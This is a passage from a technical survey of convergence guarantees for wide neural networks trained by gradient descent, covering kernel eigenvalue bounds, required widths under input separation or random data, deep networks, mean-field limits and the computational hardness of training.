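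A width of $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\lambda_0$, but it may not be polynomial in $n$ alone, because $\lambda_0$ can depend on $n$. The smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ is never larger than that of the $2\times2$ block for any pair of inputs, so one close pair is enough to make it small. If $n$ inputs are all orthogonal except for one pair at an angle of $2^{-n}$, no two are parallel, yet $1/\lambda_0^4$ is at least about $1{,}500\times16^n$. With 20 inputs, that factor is around $2\times10^{27}$, while $n^6$ is $6.4\times10^7$.

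Random data can cause the same problem in low dimension. Among 10,000 uniform points on the sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.00025 apart (the earlier figure of 0.0001 ignored constants). At that distance, $\lambda_0$ is at most about $4\times10^{-5}$, so $1/\lambda_0^4$ is at least about $4\times10^{17}$.

The speed of training has a similar hidden dependence on $n$. In *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Su and Yang (2019) criticised Du and colleagues for overlooking it. They proved that for inputs from any fixed distribution with a density, the guaranteed progress per step tends to zero as $n$ grows. This is partly because the largest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ grows in proportion to $n$ and limits the step size, while $\lambda_0$ stays below $\tfrac12$.

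Getting a width that depends on $n$ alone requires an assumption that bounds $\lambda_0$ from below. Karhadkar and colleagues, for example, derive an explicit lower bound by assuming a minimum distance between inputs.

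## Arbitrary inputs: what separation alone can guarantee

Karhadkar and colleagues make no assumption about where the inputs come from. Take any $n$ unit vectors in $d\ge3$ dimensions that are $\delta$-separated, let $\delta'$ be the distance between the closest two, and define

$$\lambda=\delta^2\left(1+\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\log d}\right)^{-3}.$$

Their 2024 theorem states that if $m\ge C\,\|X\|^2\lambda^{-1}\log(n/\varepsilon)$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the starting weights

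$$c\,\lambda\ \le\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\ \le\ C\,\delta',$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix at the start of training, and $c$ and $C$ are absolute constants. Up to logarithms, the lower bound is $\delta^2/d^3$ and the width is $\|X\|^2d^3/\delta^2$, which is never more than $nd^3/\delta^2$.

This $K$ also includes the gradients with respect to the output weights, which Du and colleagues left out of theirs. They cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the lower bound derived from the hidden weights alone also holds for $\lambda_0$.

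The theorem's lower bound on $\lambda_0$ scales as $\delta^2$, while its upper bound scales as $\delta'$. For two inputs at a small angle $\theta$, $\lambda_0$ is about $\theta/(2\pi)$, so the upper bound has the right order and the lower bound is too small by a factor of $\delta$.

The number of examples, $n$, does not appear in $\lambda$. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) use an older bound from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, in which $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $\delta/n^2$ in any dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound is better when $n^2>d^3/\delta$. In 10 dimensions with $\delta=0.1$, that means more than 100 examples.

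### Adding up coefficients over hemispheres

The proof that $\lambda_0$ is positive relied on a thin wedge of weight vectors but did not estimate its thickness. Karhadkar and colleagues supply a quantitative version. They first remove the factor $x_i\cdot x_j$ from the kernel matrix. For unit-length inputs, an inequality of Schur shows that $\lambda_0$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $M$ with entries $(\pi-\theta_{ij})/(2\pi)$, the probability that a random neuron is active on both $x_i$ and $x_j$.

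Now give each input a coefficient $z_i$, with $\sum_i z_i^2=1$. For each direction $u$ on the sphere, add up the coefficients of the inputs that lie in the hemisphere centered on $u$:

$$T(u)=\sum_{i:\ u\cdot x_i>0}z_i.$$

The function $T$ is the hemisphere transform of the coefficients. Its mean square over random directions $u$ equals $z^{\top}Mz$. The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is therefore tiny only if some unit vector of coefficients $z$ makes the total close to zero in almost every hemisphere.

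Two nearby inputs with coefficients $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ come close to doing this. The coefficients in a hemisphere have a nonzero sum only if the hemisphere contains exactly one of the inputs. The mean square of this sum is $\theta/(2\pi)$, in line with the two-input value of $\lambda_0$.

With many inputs, one has to rule out more elaborate cancellations. Karhadkar and colleagues do this with spherical harmonics, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle. Harmonics of low degree vary slowly over the sphere and those of high degree vary quickly. The hemisphere transform simply multiplies each harmonic $g_a$ by a number $\kappa_a$ that does not depend on the data. Keeping only $N$ of the harmonics gives

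$$\mathbb E_u\,T(u)^2\ \ge\ \sum_{a=1}^{N}\kappa_a^2\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,g_a(x_i)\Bigr)^2\ \ge\ \bigl(\min_a\kappa_a^2\bigr)\,\|Dz\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the matrix of values $g_a(x_i)$. The inputs now enter only through $D$. If all the harmonics vary slowly, they take nearly the same values at two nearby inputs, and $Dz$ can almost vanish. With at least a constant times $(\delta^4/2)^{-(d-2)/2}$ harmonics, $\|Dz\|^2$ is at least $N/2$ for every $z$. Closer inputs therefore require higher degrees, where $\kappa_a$ is smaller, and this is how $\delta$ gets into the bound.

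The proof also shows why separation has to hold up to sign. All the harmonics in $D$ have the same parity, so their values at $x$ and $-x$ agree up to a common sign, and $D$ cannot distinguish the two inputs.

The upper bound is much easier. For the closest pair $x_i,x_j$, putting the coefficients $\pm1/\sqrt2$ on them gives

$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\|\nabla f(x_i)-\nabla f(x_j)\|^2,$$

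and with high probability the right-hand side is at most of order $\delta'$.

### From the initial kernel matrix to training

Everything so far concerns the kernel matrix before the first training step. The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues does not cover how the weights, predictions or loss change during training. To get a guarantee about training, we can substitute a lower bound on $\lambda_0$ into a training theorem whose required width depends on $\lambda_0$. The table shows the result for two of the earlier theorems, omitting constants, logarithms and the failure probability.

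| Width sufficient for zero loss | Using $\lambda_0\gtrsim\delta/n^2$ | Using $\lambda_0\gtrsim\delta^2/d^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ (Du and colleagues, 2018) | $n^{14}/\delta^4$ | $n^6d^{12}/\delta^8$ |
| $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ (Munteanu and colleagues, 2022) | $n^6/\delta^2$ | $n^2d^6/\delta^4$ |

The entry $n^{14}/\delta^4$ appears in Zou and Gu, who improved it to $n^8/\delta^4$ with a direct argument. The bottom row is better still when the inputs are well separated, but its last entry is the square of $nd^3/\delta^2$, the width that controls the initial kernel matrix for any separated inputs. Keeping the matrix well conditioned while the weights move requires the extra width.

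### Crowding in low dimension

These widths are polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, but in a fixed dimension $\delta$ must shrink as $n$ grows, because the sphere can hold only finitely many points separated by a given distance.

In three dimensions, the limit follows from comparing areas. Suppose the closest two of $n$ points on the sphere are separated by an angle $\theta$. Then circular caps of angular radius $\theta/2$ around the points do not overlap. Each cap has area $4\pi\sin^2(\theta/4)$ and the whole sphere has area $4\pi$, so $n\sin^2(\theta/4)\le1$. For 10,000 points, this gives $\theta\le0.04$. By the two-input formula, $\lambda_0$ is then at most about 0.007 for any arrangement of the points. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument limits the smallest distance to order $n^{-1/(d-1)}$.

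Random points are much more crowded, with the closest pair at a distance of about $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, as given earlier. As in the birthday problem, this happens because there are many pairs, about $n^2/2$. A given pair lies within a distance $r$ with probability of order $r^{d-1}$, so the expected number of such pairs is of order $n^2 r^{d-1}$, which reaches 1 when $r$ is about $n^{-2/(d-1)}$.

For uniform points, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix lies between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ once $md$ exceeds $n^{1+4/(d-1)}$. For 10,000 points:

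| Input dimension $d$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Width $m$ for this bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| 11 | 0.025 to 0.16 | 36,000 |
| 101 | 0.69 to 0.83 | 140 |

In 101 dimensions the eigenvalue is of order one, and the width needed for the initial matrix is close to the parameter-count limit of about 100 neurons. A training theorem with width $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ requires far more, about $2\times10^8$ neurons in 101 dimensions and between $10^{16}$ and $10^{24}$ in three.

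The figures in the table are rough because the omitted logarithms are sizable. With a failure probability of 0.1, the full expression for the lower bound, before multiplying by the unknown constant, is about $7\times10^{-13}$ in three dimensions and 0.015 in 101 dimensions. The bound is still much smaller in three dimensions.

The typical smallest distance can be written as

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}=e^{-2\log n/(d-1)},$$

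so it stays away from zero only if $d$ grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. To keep it above $\tfrac12$, $d-1$ must be at least $2\log_2n$. That means 28 dimensions for 10,000 points and 41 for a million, or two more dimensions each time the number of points doubles. Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that growth of order $\log n$ is both necessary and sufficient for the eigenvalue to stay of order one, up to logarithms. Choosing the points by hand would not avoid this, because the cap argument also allows only exponentially many points in $d$ at any fixed separation.

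The theory can still handle inputs of fixed dimension if the width is allowed to grow quickly with $n$. For example, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies nested regression problems with inputs drawn from a bounded density on a bounded set. It proves a lower bound on the smallest kernel eigenvalue that holds with high probability, and obtains a width polynomial in $n$. Training stops early because the goal is accurate prediction rather than interpolation. A bounded density rules out heavy clustering, so the birthday count still applies. Some inputs nearly coincide, but the closest pair is typically no closer than a power of $1/n$.

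### Separated inputs and deep networks

With several hidden layers, each layer after the first receives the outputs of another random layer, and a proof has to show that these outputs remain separated. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, did this for ReLU networks. They consider unit-length inputs at least $\delta$ apart, all with last coordinate $1/\sqrt2$. The fixed coordinate acts as a bias term. It also makes an "up to sign" condition unnecessary, because the last coordinate of $x_i+x_j$ is $\sqrt2$ and so no two inputs are close to opposite.

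For a network with $q$ hidden layers of width $m$, they prove that gradient descent from random weights drives the loss below any target $\epsilon$ once $m$ exceeds a polynomial in $n$, $q$ and $1/\delta$. The number of steps grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and neither the step count nor the required width depends on the input dimension. They prove similar results for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, and for convolutional and residual networks.

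The proof starts by showing that random layers preserve separation. If two inputs are $\delta$ apart, their representations in every layer are at least a constant times $\delta$ apart. A cruder argument would lose a factor at each layer and end with a width exponential in $q$. Next, Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that small movements of the weights switch only a small fraction of the neurons. They then bound the gradient from below. Each example contributes a term to the gradient, and the terms could cancel. But since the representations differ, fixing one example's contribution leaves enough randomness in the others to make complete cancellation unlikely. For a network with one output, the result is

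$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\delta m}{n^2}\,L$$

for all weights in a small neighbourhood of the starting point. Wang's inequality has the same form, but there the constant may shrink during training. Here it has a fixed lower bound, so a small gradient implies a small loss, and the remaining task is to show that training finishes before the weights leave the neighbourhood.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to make their polynomial small, and they blame most of its size on a worst-case treatment of the corner in ReLU. Zou and Gu give the width as

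$$\frac{n^{24}q^{12}}{\delta^8},\qquad\text{which they reduce to}\qquad\frac{n^{8}q^{12}}{\delta^4},$$

for one output and up to logarithms. They use a tighter lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of how far the weights travel. For 1,000 examples, three hidden layers and $\delta=0.5$, the two expressions come to about $10^{80}$ and $10^{31}$ neurons per layer.

In *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) need a far smaller width, of order $n^2q$, but for a different training method. They assume a bound on $|x_i\cdot x_j|$, which is another form of separation up to sign, and at least order $\log n$ layers. A second set of random weights, which they never train, determines which neurons are active on each example. Neurons therefore cannot switch on or off during training, which removes the most demanding part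 of the usual proof. After training, they convert the result into an ordinary ReLU network of the same size with the same outputs on the training set. This finds an interpolating ReLU network, but it does not show that gradient descent on the ReLU network itself would succeed at that width.

Karhadkar and colleagues also extend their eigenvalue bound to deep networks whose layers do not get wider with depth. The lower bound weakens to about $\delta^4/d^3$, for a first layer of width about $nd^3/\delta^4$. The upper bound is proportional to the number of layers and does not depend on the distance between inputs, so it cannot show how much closely spaced inputs reduce the eigenvalue in a deep network. These bounds also hold only at the start of training.

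### Any dataset at all, but only small gradients

Without separation, the data may contain identical inputs with different labels, so a theorem cannot guarantee zero loss. It can still guarantee that the gradient becomes small. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves this for fully connected networks of any width and depth, from any starting weights and on any dataset. Wang's earlier theorem of this kind required non-degenerate data and a width greater than $nd$.

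The restrictions are on the activation and the step size. The activation must have a derivative that changes at a bounded rate, which admits tanh, softplus and the smoothed ReLU variants GELU and SiLU but excludes ReLU. The step size has to adapt because the loss can curve more and more sharply as the weights grow. Mu and Klabjan bound this effect by a polynomial of degree $2q$ in the size of the weights and choose

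$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\rho\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{L(W_t)}\bigr)\sum_{i=0}^{2q}\|W_t\|^i},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the architecture, the loss function and the size of the inputs. Every step then lowers the loss by at least $\eta_t\|\nabla L(W_t)\|^2/(2q+2)$. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the sum of $\eta_t\|\nabla L(W_t)\|^2$ over all steps is finite. The weights may grow forever, but slowly enough that $\eta_t$ shrinks no faster than $t^{-q/(q+1)}$. The steps therefore add up to at least order $T^{1/(q+1)}$, and

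$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L(W_t)\|^2=O\bigl(T^{-1/(q+1)}\bigr).$$

Cutting this bound by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many steps with one hidden layer and 10,000 times as many with three.

This implies little about the loss. For example, if a tanh network with no biases and a linear output starts with all its weights at zero, its output and gradient are both zero. Gradient descent then never changes the weights or reduces the loss, but the theorem holds from the first step, whatever the labels are.

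The stationary point may also lie at infinity. Mu and Klabjan trained networks of different depths, whose layers shared their weights, on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The shallowest network's loss fell quickly and then levelled off above all the others'. When they trained this network for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, its weights kept growing although the loss seemed to have settled.

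### Infinitely many neurons

Letting the width $m$ go to infinity also avoids a separation condition. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models beyond homogeneous nonlinearities* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends an approach that Chizat and Bach introduced in 2018. The paper divides the network's output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, so each neuron moves a substantial distance during training and the network leaves the lazy regime. In the limit, a probability distribution over neurons replaces the individual neurons, and training gradually changes this distribution.

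Their theorem shows that if the distribution of neurons converges in the Wasserstein-2 distance, its limit has the lowest possible loss. They assume this convergence rather than prove it. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The argument is by contradiction. For one output and squared loss, write $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ for the current errors and

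$$g(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\sigma\bigl(\theta\cdot(x_i,1)\bigr)$$

for the average product of the errors with the response of a neuron whose hidden weights and bias are $\theta$. The output weight $a$ of such a neuron changes at the rate $-g(\theta)$. Suppose the distribution approaches a limit that is not optimal. Petit and colleagues construct a region of neurons, an "escape region", in which $a\,g(\theta)$ stays below a negative constant for the rest of training, so that $a^2$ grows without bound. They assume that the starting distribution covers the whole parameter space, so some fraction of the neurons lies in this region. The mean-square size of the neurons then grows forever, which is impossible if the distribution converges.

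Constructing the escape region requires assumptions on the inputs that depend on the activation. For bounded activations such as tanh, one result requires the inputs to have a continuous density that decays fast enough at large distances. Another result, for softplus, GELU and similar activations, also requires a density. A finite training set has no density, so these two results apply to the average loss over a population of inputs and do not directly cover the training loss.

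A third result of Petit and colleagues does allow finite datasets, but it requires that whenever the loss is not yet minimal, $g(\theta)^2$ has a local maximum that curves downward in every direction. This condition can fail on data that are easy for the kernel approach. The function $g$ depends on $\theta$ only through the $n$ numbers $\theta\cdot(x_i,1)$, while $\theta$ has $d+1$ entries. With $n\le d$ examples, $\theta$ can therefore always move in some direction without changing $g$, and no maximum curves downward in that direction. The result thus excludes orthogonal inputs, which give the largest possible $\lambda_0$.

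Petit and colleagues deduce that, if convergence holds, a sufficiently wide finite network gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss, but their theorem gives no figure for the required width.

### Narrow networks and computational hardness

For narrow networks on arbitrary data, complexity theory limits what any training method can achieve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it (one whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem) would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

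*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimizing training error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron, by translating the set-cover problem into a training set. Set cover means choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Each set gets a weight, and each element gets a training example with label zero. The neuron outputs zero on that example only if the sum of an additional weight $w_1$ and the weights of the sets containing the element is at most zero. When $w_1$ is positive, at least one of those sets must have a negative weight, which corresponds to choosing that set.

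Deciding whether a perfect fit exists is easier for one neuron than for two. With one neuron, each positive label requires $w\cdot x_i=y_i$ and each zero label requires $w\cdot x_i\le0$, and linear programming solves such systems quickly. With two neurons, one also has to decide which neurons are active on each example. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) reports that deciding whether two neurons can fit the data perfectly is NP-hard.

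In low dimension there are fewer ways to make that choice. A hyperplane can split $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in at most order $n^d$ ways, so $k$ neurons have at most order $n^{dk}$ joint activation patterns. For each pattern and each choice of output signs, finding the best weights is a convex problem. Solving all of these problems takes polynomial time if $d$ and $k$ are both fixed. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed $d$ and a small network of fixed architecture. But *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that when $k$ is not fixed, training is NP-hard even for inputs in the plane, and for any fixed target error.

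Solving the training problem exactly may be harder than any problem in NP. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), it is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

These hardness results don't contradict the convergence theorems for wide networks, because they concern networks so small that it is hard to tell whether they can fit the data. Once the width reaches $4\lceil n/d\rceil$, a fit exists for any labels on inputs in general position. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a fit when the first hidden layer has enough neurons.

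Unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, the hardness results rule out a guarantee that gradient descent finds the lowest loss in polynomial time for every dataset and every width. This remains true if the inputs must be distinct or separated by some unspecified distance, so a theorem for narrow networks must assume more about the data. The results leave open whether gradient descent succeeds at widths between the parameter-count limit of about $n/d$ neurons and the $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ required by the best theorem above for separated inputs, because they concern how hard the problem is for all algorithms rather than how gradient descent behaves.

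## Random inputs: why the same proof needs fewer neurons

Suppose the $n$ inputs are independent and uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$. For 10,000 such inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the 2018 theorem of Du and colleagues requires about $10^{24}$ neurons, ignoring constants. By 2022, proofs using the same lazy-regime argument needed only about $10^4$. The reduction comes partly from better proofs, which help with any inputs, and partly from three properties of random data.

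### What random inputs provide

The inputs are nearly perpendicular, with typical inner products of order $1/\sqrt d$. Among 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the most strongly correlated of the 50 million pairs has a correlation of about 0.18.

Random inputs are also well dispersed. The squared spectral norm of the data, $\|X\|^2$, is the largest value of $\sum_i(x_i\cdot v)^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. Adding this sum over $d$ perpendicular directions gives $n$, so $\|X\|^2$ is at least $n/d$ for every dataset. It reaches its maximum of $n$ when all the inputs are parallel. For random inputs, $\|X\|$ is close to $1+\sqrt{n/d}$. With 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, $\|X\|^2$ is about 17, and its possible values range from 10 to 10,000.

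Finally, the infinite-width kernel matrix is well conditioned, in the sense that $\lambda_0$ stays above a positive constant. To see why, write $\gamma=x_i\cdot x_j$ and expand the ReLU kernel in powers:

$$H^\infty_{ij}=\frac{\gamma}{4}+\frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\gamma^2+\frac{\gamma^4}{6}+\frac{3\gamma^6}{40}+\cdots\right).$$

By a theorem of Schur, every entrywise power of the matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues. The coefficients are all positive, so $\lambda_0$ is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of any single term. When $n>d$, the linear term only shows that $\lambda_0\ge 0$, because the matrix of inner products has rank at most $d$. The quadratic term can give a positive bound for larger $n$. Its entries $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ are inner products of longer vectors, which list all products of two coordinates of $x_i$ and of $x_j$. These vectors have $d(d+1)/2$ distinct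 entries, so up to about $d^2/2$ of them can be linearly independent. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use this term to show that $\lambda_0$ is very likely of order one for random inputs when $n$ lies between $d$ and a small multiple of $d^2$. For 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, a standard random-matrix estimate puts $\lambda_0$ at about 0.2.

With more than about $d^2/2$ examples, the matrix of squares also has zero eigenvalues, so Razborov uses higher powers. For a million inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the matrix of sixth powers has 1 on its diagonal, and the other entries in a typical row add up to about 0.015. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore close to 1, and multiplying by the coefficient $3/(80\pi)$ gives a lower bound of about 0.012 on $\lambda_0$. The same argument works when $n$ grows like any fixed power of $d$, although the constant shrinks as that power increases.

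### Width bounds with the data left in

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved two theorems in 2019 that keep $\|X\|$ and the kernel eigenvalue as explicit factors. They fix the output weights, half of them positive and half negative, and train only the hidden weights, on arbitrary labels. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the activation in use, so that $\lambda=\lambda_0$ for ReLU. Up to constants, gradient descent drives the loss to zero with high probability once

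$$m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{n\,\|X\|^2}{\lambda^2}\quad\text{(smooth activations)},\qquad m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{n\,\|X\|^6}{\lambda^4}\quad\text{(ReLU)}.$$

Smooth here means that the first and second derivatives are bounded, as they are for softplus.

The proof tracks the Jacobian $J$, the $n\times md$ matrix whose rows are the gradients of the $n$ predictions. Since the kernel matrix equals $JJ^\top$, the smallest singular value of $J$ starts at about $\sqrt\lambda$. Training succeeds if $J$ never changes by more than a small fraction of $\sqrt\lambda$.

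Du and colleagues bound the movement of each neuron separately, whereas Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound the movement of all the weights together. As long as the singular values of $J$ stay above order $\sqrt\lambda$, each unit of distance that the weights travel reduces the norm of the error vector by at least order $\sqrt\lambda$. For labels of ordinary size, that norm starts at order $\sqrt n$, so the weights travel a total distance of at most order $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. Combining Du and colleagues' bounds over all $m$ neurons would give a bound of order $n/\lambda$ instead. This improvement holds for any inputs.

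With a smooth activation, $J$ changes by at most order $\|X\|/\sqrt m$ per unit of distance, and so by at most order $\|X\|\sqrt{n/(\lambda m)}$ over the whole path. Requiring this total change to be well below $\sqrt\lambda$ gives the first bound.

With ReLU, $J$ changes only when neurons switch on or off. If at most $s$ neurons switch on any one input, $J$ changes by at most order $\|X\|\sqrt{s/m}$. To bound $s$, recall that only about $0.8Rm$ neurons start within a distance $R$ of the switching boundary for a given input. So if $s$ neurons switch on the same input, about half of them must have started at least order $s/m$ from the boundary. The squared distance that the weights travel is then at least of order $s\,(s/m)^2$. It is also at most of order $n/\lambda$, which gives

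$$\frac sm\ \lesssim\ \left(\frac{n}{\lambda m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, making the network eight times as wide only halves this bound on the fraction of neurons that switch. Requiring $\|X\|^2s/m$ to be well below $\lambda$ gives the ReLU bound, in which $\|X\|^2$ appears cubed.

Substituting the values for random inputs, one at a time and without constants, gives the following widths.

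| | Smooth activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | $n\Vert X\Vert^2/\lambda^2$ | $n\Vert X\Vert^6/\lambda^4$ |
| With $\lambda$ of order 1 | $n\Vert X\Vert^2$ | $n\Vert X\Vert^6$ |
| With $\Vert X\Vert^2$ of order $n/d$ | $n\cdot(n/d)=n^2/d$ | $n\cdot(n/d)^3=n^4/d^3$ |
| For $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$ | $10^5$ | $10^7$ |

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state these results for $n$ between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$. Both widths equal $n$ when $n=d$, and they grow to $n^{1.5}$ and $n^{2.5}$ when $n=d^2$. The smooth bound is equivalent to $md\gtrsim n^2$, so the number of weights must exceed the square of the number of examples, whereas the parameter-count limit requires only $md\approx n$.

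Training is also guaranteed to be faster with random inputs. Each step multiplies the length of the error vector by at most $1-c\lambda/\|X\|^2$, where $c$ is a constant, so reaching a given accuracy takes on the order of $n/d$ steps when the inputs are random. For 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 10 steps, compared with $n^2$, or $10^8$, in the theorem of Du and colleagues. For smooth activations, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent that uses one random example per step. It takes on the order of $n^2/d$ steps, which is again about $n/d$ passes through the data.

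For inputs that are only assumed to be separated, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi combine the same ReLU theorem with their lower bound on $\lambda_0$, of order $\delta/n^2$, and obtain a width of order $n^9\|X\|^6/\delta^4$. In the worst case for $\|X\|$, this is $n^{12}/\delta^4$. Random inputs remove a factor of $d^3$ because they are well dispersed. They also allow a constant to replace the pessimistic bound on $\lambda_0$, which removes a factor of $n^8/\delta^4$, usually far larger than $d^3$.

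### When all the inputs share a direction

A small change to the random dataset separates the effect of dispersion from the effect of $\lambda_0$. Let $e_0$ be a fixed unit vector, draw $u_1,\dots,u_n$ independently and uniformly from the unit vectors perpendicular to $e_0$, and set

$$x_i=\frac{e_0+u_i}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a random version of the earlier example of 100 vectors with pairwise correlation $\tfrac12$, and its inputs are about as well separated.

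The kernel matrix stays well conditioned. With $\rho=u_i\cdot u_j$, the squared inner product of two inputs is

$$(x_i\cdot x_j)^2=\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)^2=\frac14+\frac\rho2+\frac{\rho^2}{4}.$$

The matrices from the constant and linear parts have no negative eigenvalues. The last part is a quarter of the matrix of squares for the random vectors $u_i$, and its smallest eigenvalue is of order one as long as $n$ is at most a small multiple of $d^2$. So $\lambda_0$ is still of order one. For 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, it falls from about 0.2 to about 0.1.

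The spectral norm changes far more. In the direction $e_0$ alone, the sum of squares is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i\cdot e_0)^2=\frac n2,$$

so $\|X\|^2$ rises from about 17 to about 5,000. Inserting $n/2$ into the two bounds of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gives $n^2/2$ for smooth activations and $n^4/8$ for ReLU. Without constants, the widths for this example increase from $10^5$ to $10^8$ and from $10^7$ to $10^{16}$. Since $\lambda_0$ has barely moved, the lost factors of $d$ and $d^3$ are due to dispersion.

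Gradient descent really does train more slowly on this dataset, as the guarantee suggests. Most entries of $H^\infty$ are close to $\tfrac16$, so its largest eigenvalue is about $n/6\approx1{,}700$, compared with about 5 for the original random inputs. In the lazy regime, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The steps must therefore be hundreds of times smaller, although the smallest eigenvalue has only halved. There is no similar evidence that the network must be wider, because $n^4$ is only a sufficient width. Anyone with data like these can also subtract the average input and rescale, which almost recovers the vectors $u_i$.

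### Measuring correlation in other ways

Song and Yang describe the data with other numbers. For a single neuron with weight vector $w$, let $H(w)$ be the matrix with entry $x_i\cdot x_j$ if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. Averaging $H(w)$ over Gaussian $w$ gives $H^\infty$. Their parameter $\alpha$ is an upper bound on $\|H(w)-H^\infty\|$, the most by which one neuron's matrix can differ from the average. Their parameter $\theta$ bounds the correlation of every pair:

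$$|x_i\cdot x_j|\le\frac{\theta}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{for all }i\ne j.$$

A third parameter, $\beta$, measures the variance of $H(w)$ and affects only the width needed to control the kernel matrix at the start of training. Up to logarithmic factors, that width is $\beta/\lambda_0^2+\alpha/\lambda_0$, whereas Du and colleagues have $n^2/\lambda_0^2$.

For training, Song and Yang prove three bounds, each using more information about the inputs:

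$$\frac{n^4}{\lambda_0^4},\qquad\frac{n^3\alpha}{\lambda_0^4},\qquad\frac{n^2\alpha(\alpha+\theta^2)}{\lambda_0^4},$$

again up to logarithms. Both $\alpha$ and $\theta^2$ can be as large as $n$, in which case all three are of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$. The gain from $\alpha$ comes partly from using $\|X\|$ where Du and colleagues used the triangle inequality. The gain from $\theta$ arises because a switching neuron can change an off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix only in proportion to the correlation of the two inputs.

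For random inputs, $\alpha$ is at most $\|X\|^2$, which is of order $n/d$. Pairwise correlations of order $1/\sqrt d$ make $\theta^2$ of order $n/d$ as well, up to a logarithm. (In a numerical check by Song and Yang with 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions, where $n/d=5$, the deviation $\|H(w)-H^\infty\|$ never exceeded 6 for 1,000 random neurons.) The third bound is then

$$n^2\cdot\frac nd\cdot\frac nd=\frac{n^4}{d^2}.$$

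On the dataset with a shared direction, $\alpha$ and $\theta^2$ are both of order $n$, so the width returns to $n^4$, as in the other ReLU theorem. The bound is still loose for very favourable data, such as orthonormal inputs. These have $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\theta=0$, so the bound gives a width of order $n^2$, while the earlier calculation gave $n$.

He (2022), in *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets*, objects that extra assumptions of this kind either fail or are hard to verify in practical applications. The claim that they are hard to verify seems too strong here, because one can compute $\theta$, $\|X\|$ and $\lambda_0$ directly from a dataset of moderate size, and $\alpha$ is never larger than $\|X\|^2$. This doesn't settle whether these numbers are small for real data.

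### Using every subset of the data

In the ReLU argument of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, the bound on $s$ covers the input on which the most neurons switch. The proof then allows that many switches on each of the $n$ inputs. Razborov shows that random inputs cannot all have that many switches.

Suppose that at least $s$ neurons switch on each of $d$ inputs. The $d$ inputs are nearly perpendicular, so moving a neuron's weights towards the boundary for one of them does little to move it towards the boundary for the others. The weights must pay for the switches on each input almost separately. The squared distance they travel is therefore at least of order $d\,s^3/m^2$, where before it was $s^3/m^2$. The total available is still of order $n$ (taking $\lambda_0$ to be of order one and ignoring logarithms), so

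$$\frac sm\ \lesssim\ \left(\frac{n}{dm}\right)^{1/3}.$$

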